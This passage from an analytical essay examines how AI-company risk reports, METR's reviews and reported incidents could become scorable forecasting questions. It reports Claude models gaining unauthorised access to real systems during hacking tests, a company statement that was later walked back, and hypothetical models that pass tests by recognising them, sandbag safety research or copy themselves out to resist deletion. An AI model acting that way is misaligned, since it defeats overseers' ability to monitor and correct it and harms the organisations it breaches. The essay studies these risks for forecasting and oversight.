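| Period | Three years | Models up to July 15, 2026 |
| Systems | Any AI | Anthropic's own, chiefly Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" |
| Threshold | "High", or about 50% at full speed | "Low" |

July 15 determines which models the rating covers, but the harm could come much later if, for example, a model had hidden a flaw in its successor's training. An earlier Anthropic report explicitly included delayed harm. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its models posed no significant risk of autonomous actions "that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". A judge would have to decide how large a contribution counts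 as significant and how long after the actions an outcome can still count.

Anthropic's 2026 rating rests on smaller claims that also express probabilities in words. It calls severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive "very unlikely", and says that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate the catastrophic harm it could cause. One reader might take this to mean a 2% chance of such misalignment and a 70% chance that the safeguards work, which leaves a risk of 0.6%. Another might assume 8% and 55%, which leaves 3.6%. Without an agreed figure for each phrase, both readers can accept every step of the argument and still reach estimates that differ by a factor of six.

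The "very unlikely" rests on four weaker claims. Experience with earlier models and the results of Anthropic's alignment tests each make such misalignment "unlikely", and two arguments about training each make it "somewhat unlikely". Several pieces of weak evidence can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Suppose the chance of misalignment starts at 50%, and each of two tests alone would lower it to 20%. If the tests are independent, together they would lower it to about 6%. But if a model can recognize when it is being tested, it might pass both despite being misaligned, and the second test would add almost no evidence. Anthropic lists this awareness among the report's limitations.

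METR examined the rating in October. In their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

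How long the rating will last depends on why the models are safe. The next generation may also be safe if the reason is good training, but if the reason is that the models can't do much damage, the rating will stop being valid as they improve. The rating doesn't cover Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released after July 15.

Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. Still, anyone using such a review to settle a forecasting question should specify what access the reviewers must have and whether the company can block publication.

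A scorable version might say that there is less than a 1% chance that the covered models, acting against Anthropic's intentions, will help cause an event with at least 1,000 deaths by July 2028. A panel with access to the models' logs could decide whether this had happened. But people would probably learn very little from the outcome about whether the company had been careful or lucky. If the true risk is 1%, there is a 99% chance that no such event happens in those two years, and if it is 10%, there is still a 90% chance.

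### Warning signs

Forecasters can get more frequent feedback by asking about events that should come before a disaster. Companies already set thresholds for this purpose. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after METR had received extensive non-public data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

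These findings are consistent, because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. But someone who used the threshold as a stand-in for catastrophe would have raised the alarm despite the low overall rating. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated AI research since its previous report, so anyone writing a question would have to specify which version counts.

Incidents seem easier to count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during tests of hacking ability. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

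The number of incidents counted depended on how hard Anthropic looked. It found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts and announced them on July 30. It then found a fourth, from January, in transcripts the scan had missed. In a wider search, Anthropic started with 481 million transcripts, picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and had Claude review them. It found no other incidents as serious. The UK AI Security Institute separately reported an incident from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5, so the answer to a question about "incidents involving Claude" could have been three, four or five. Such a question would also have rewarded companies that don't search, since they have nothing to report.

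People also disagreed about what the incidents meant. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. One is that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, a statement it later walked back. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

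Break-ins can overstate or understate the risk of a takeover. A model that breaks into a real company because it believes the company is simulated may pose little danger of a takeover. But a model planning a takeover might avoid break-ins, because they attract attention, and quietly do poor work on safety research instead. Anthropic's wider search would probably miss that, since its first stage looked only for signs of internet access.

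A well-defined warning sign may not bring people who disagree about the risk closer together. In the persuasion tournament, the participants most and least worried about AI gave very different forecasts for extinction but surprisingly similar ones for 45 shorter-run indicators. If both sides give an 80% chance that Claude will break into another system by 2028, neither has a reason to move toward the other if it happens.

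A sign is more useful when the two sides give it different probabilities. Suppose worried forecasters see a 60% chance that by 2028 a model in ordinary commercial use will copy itself to an outside server and resist deletion, and skeptics see a 5% chance. Someone who had thought the two camps equally likely to be right should favor the worried camp by 12 to 1 if this happens, and the skeptics by a little over 2 to 1 (95% against 40%) if it doesn't.
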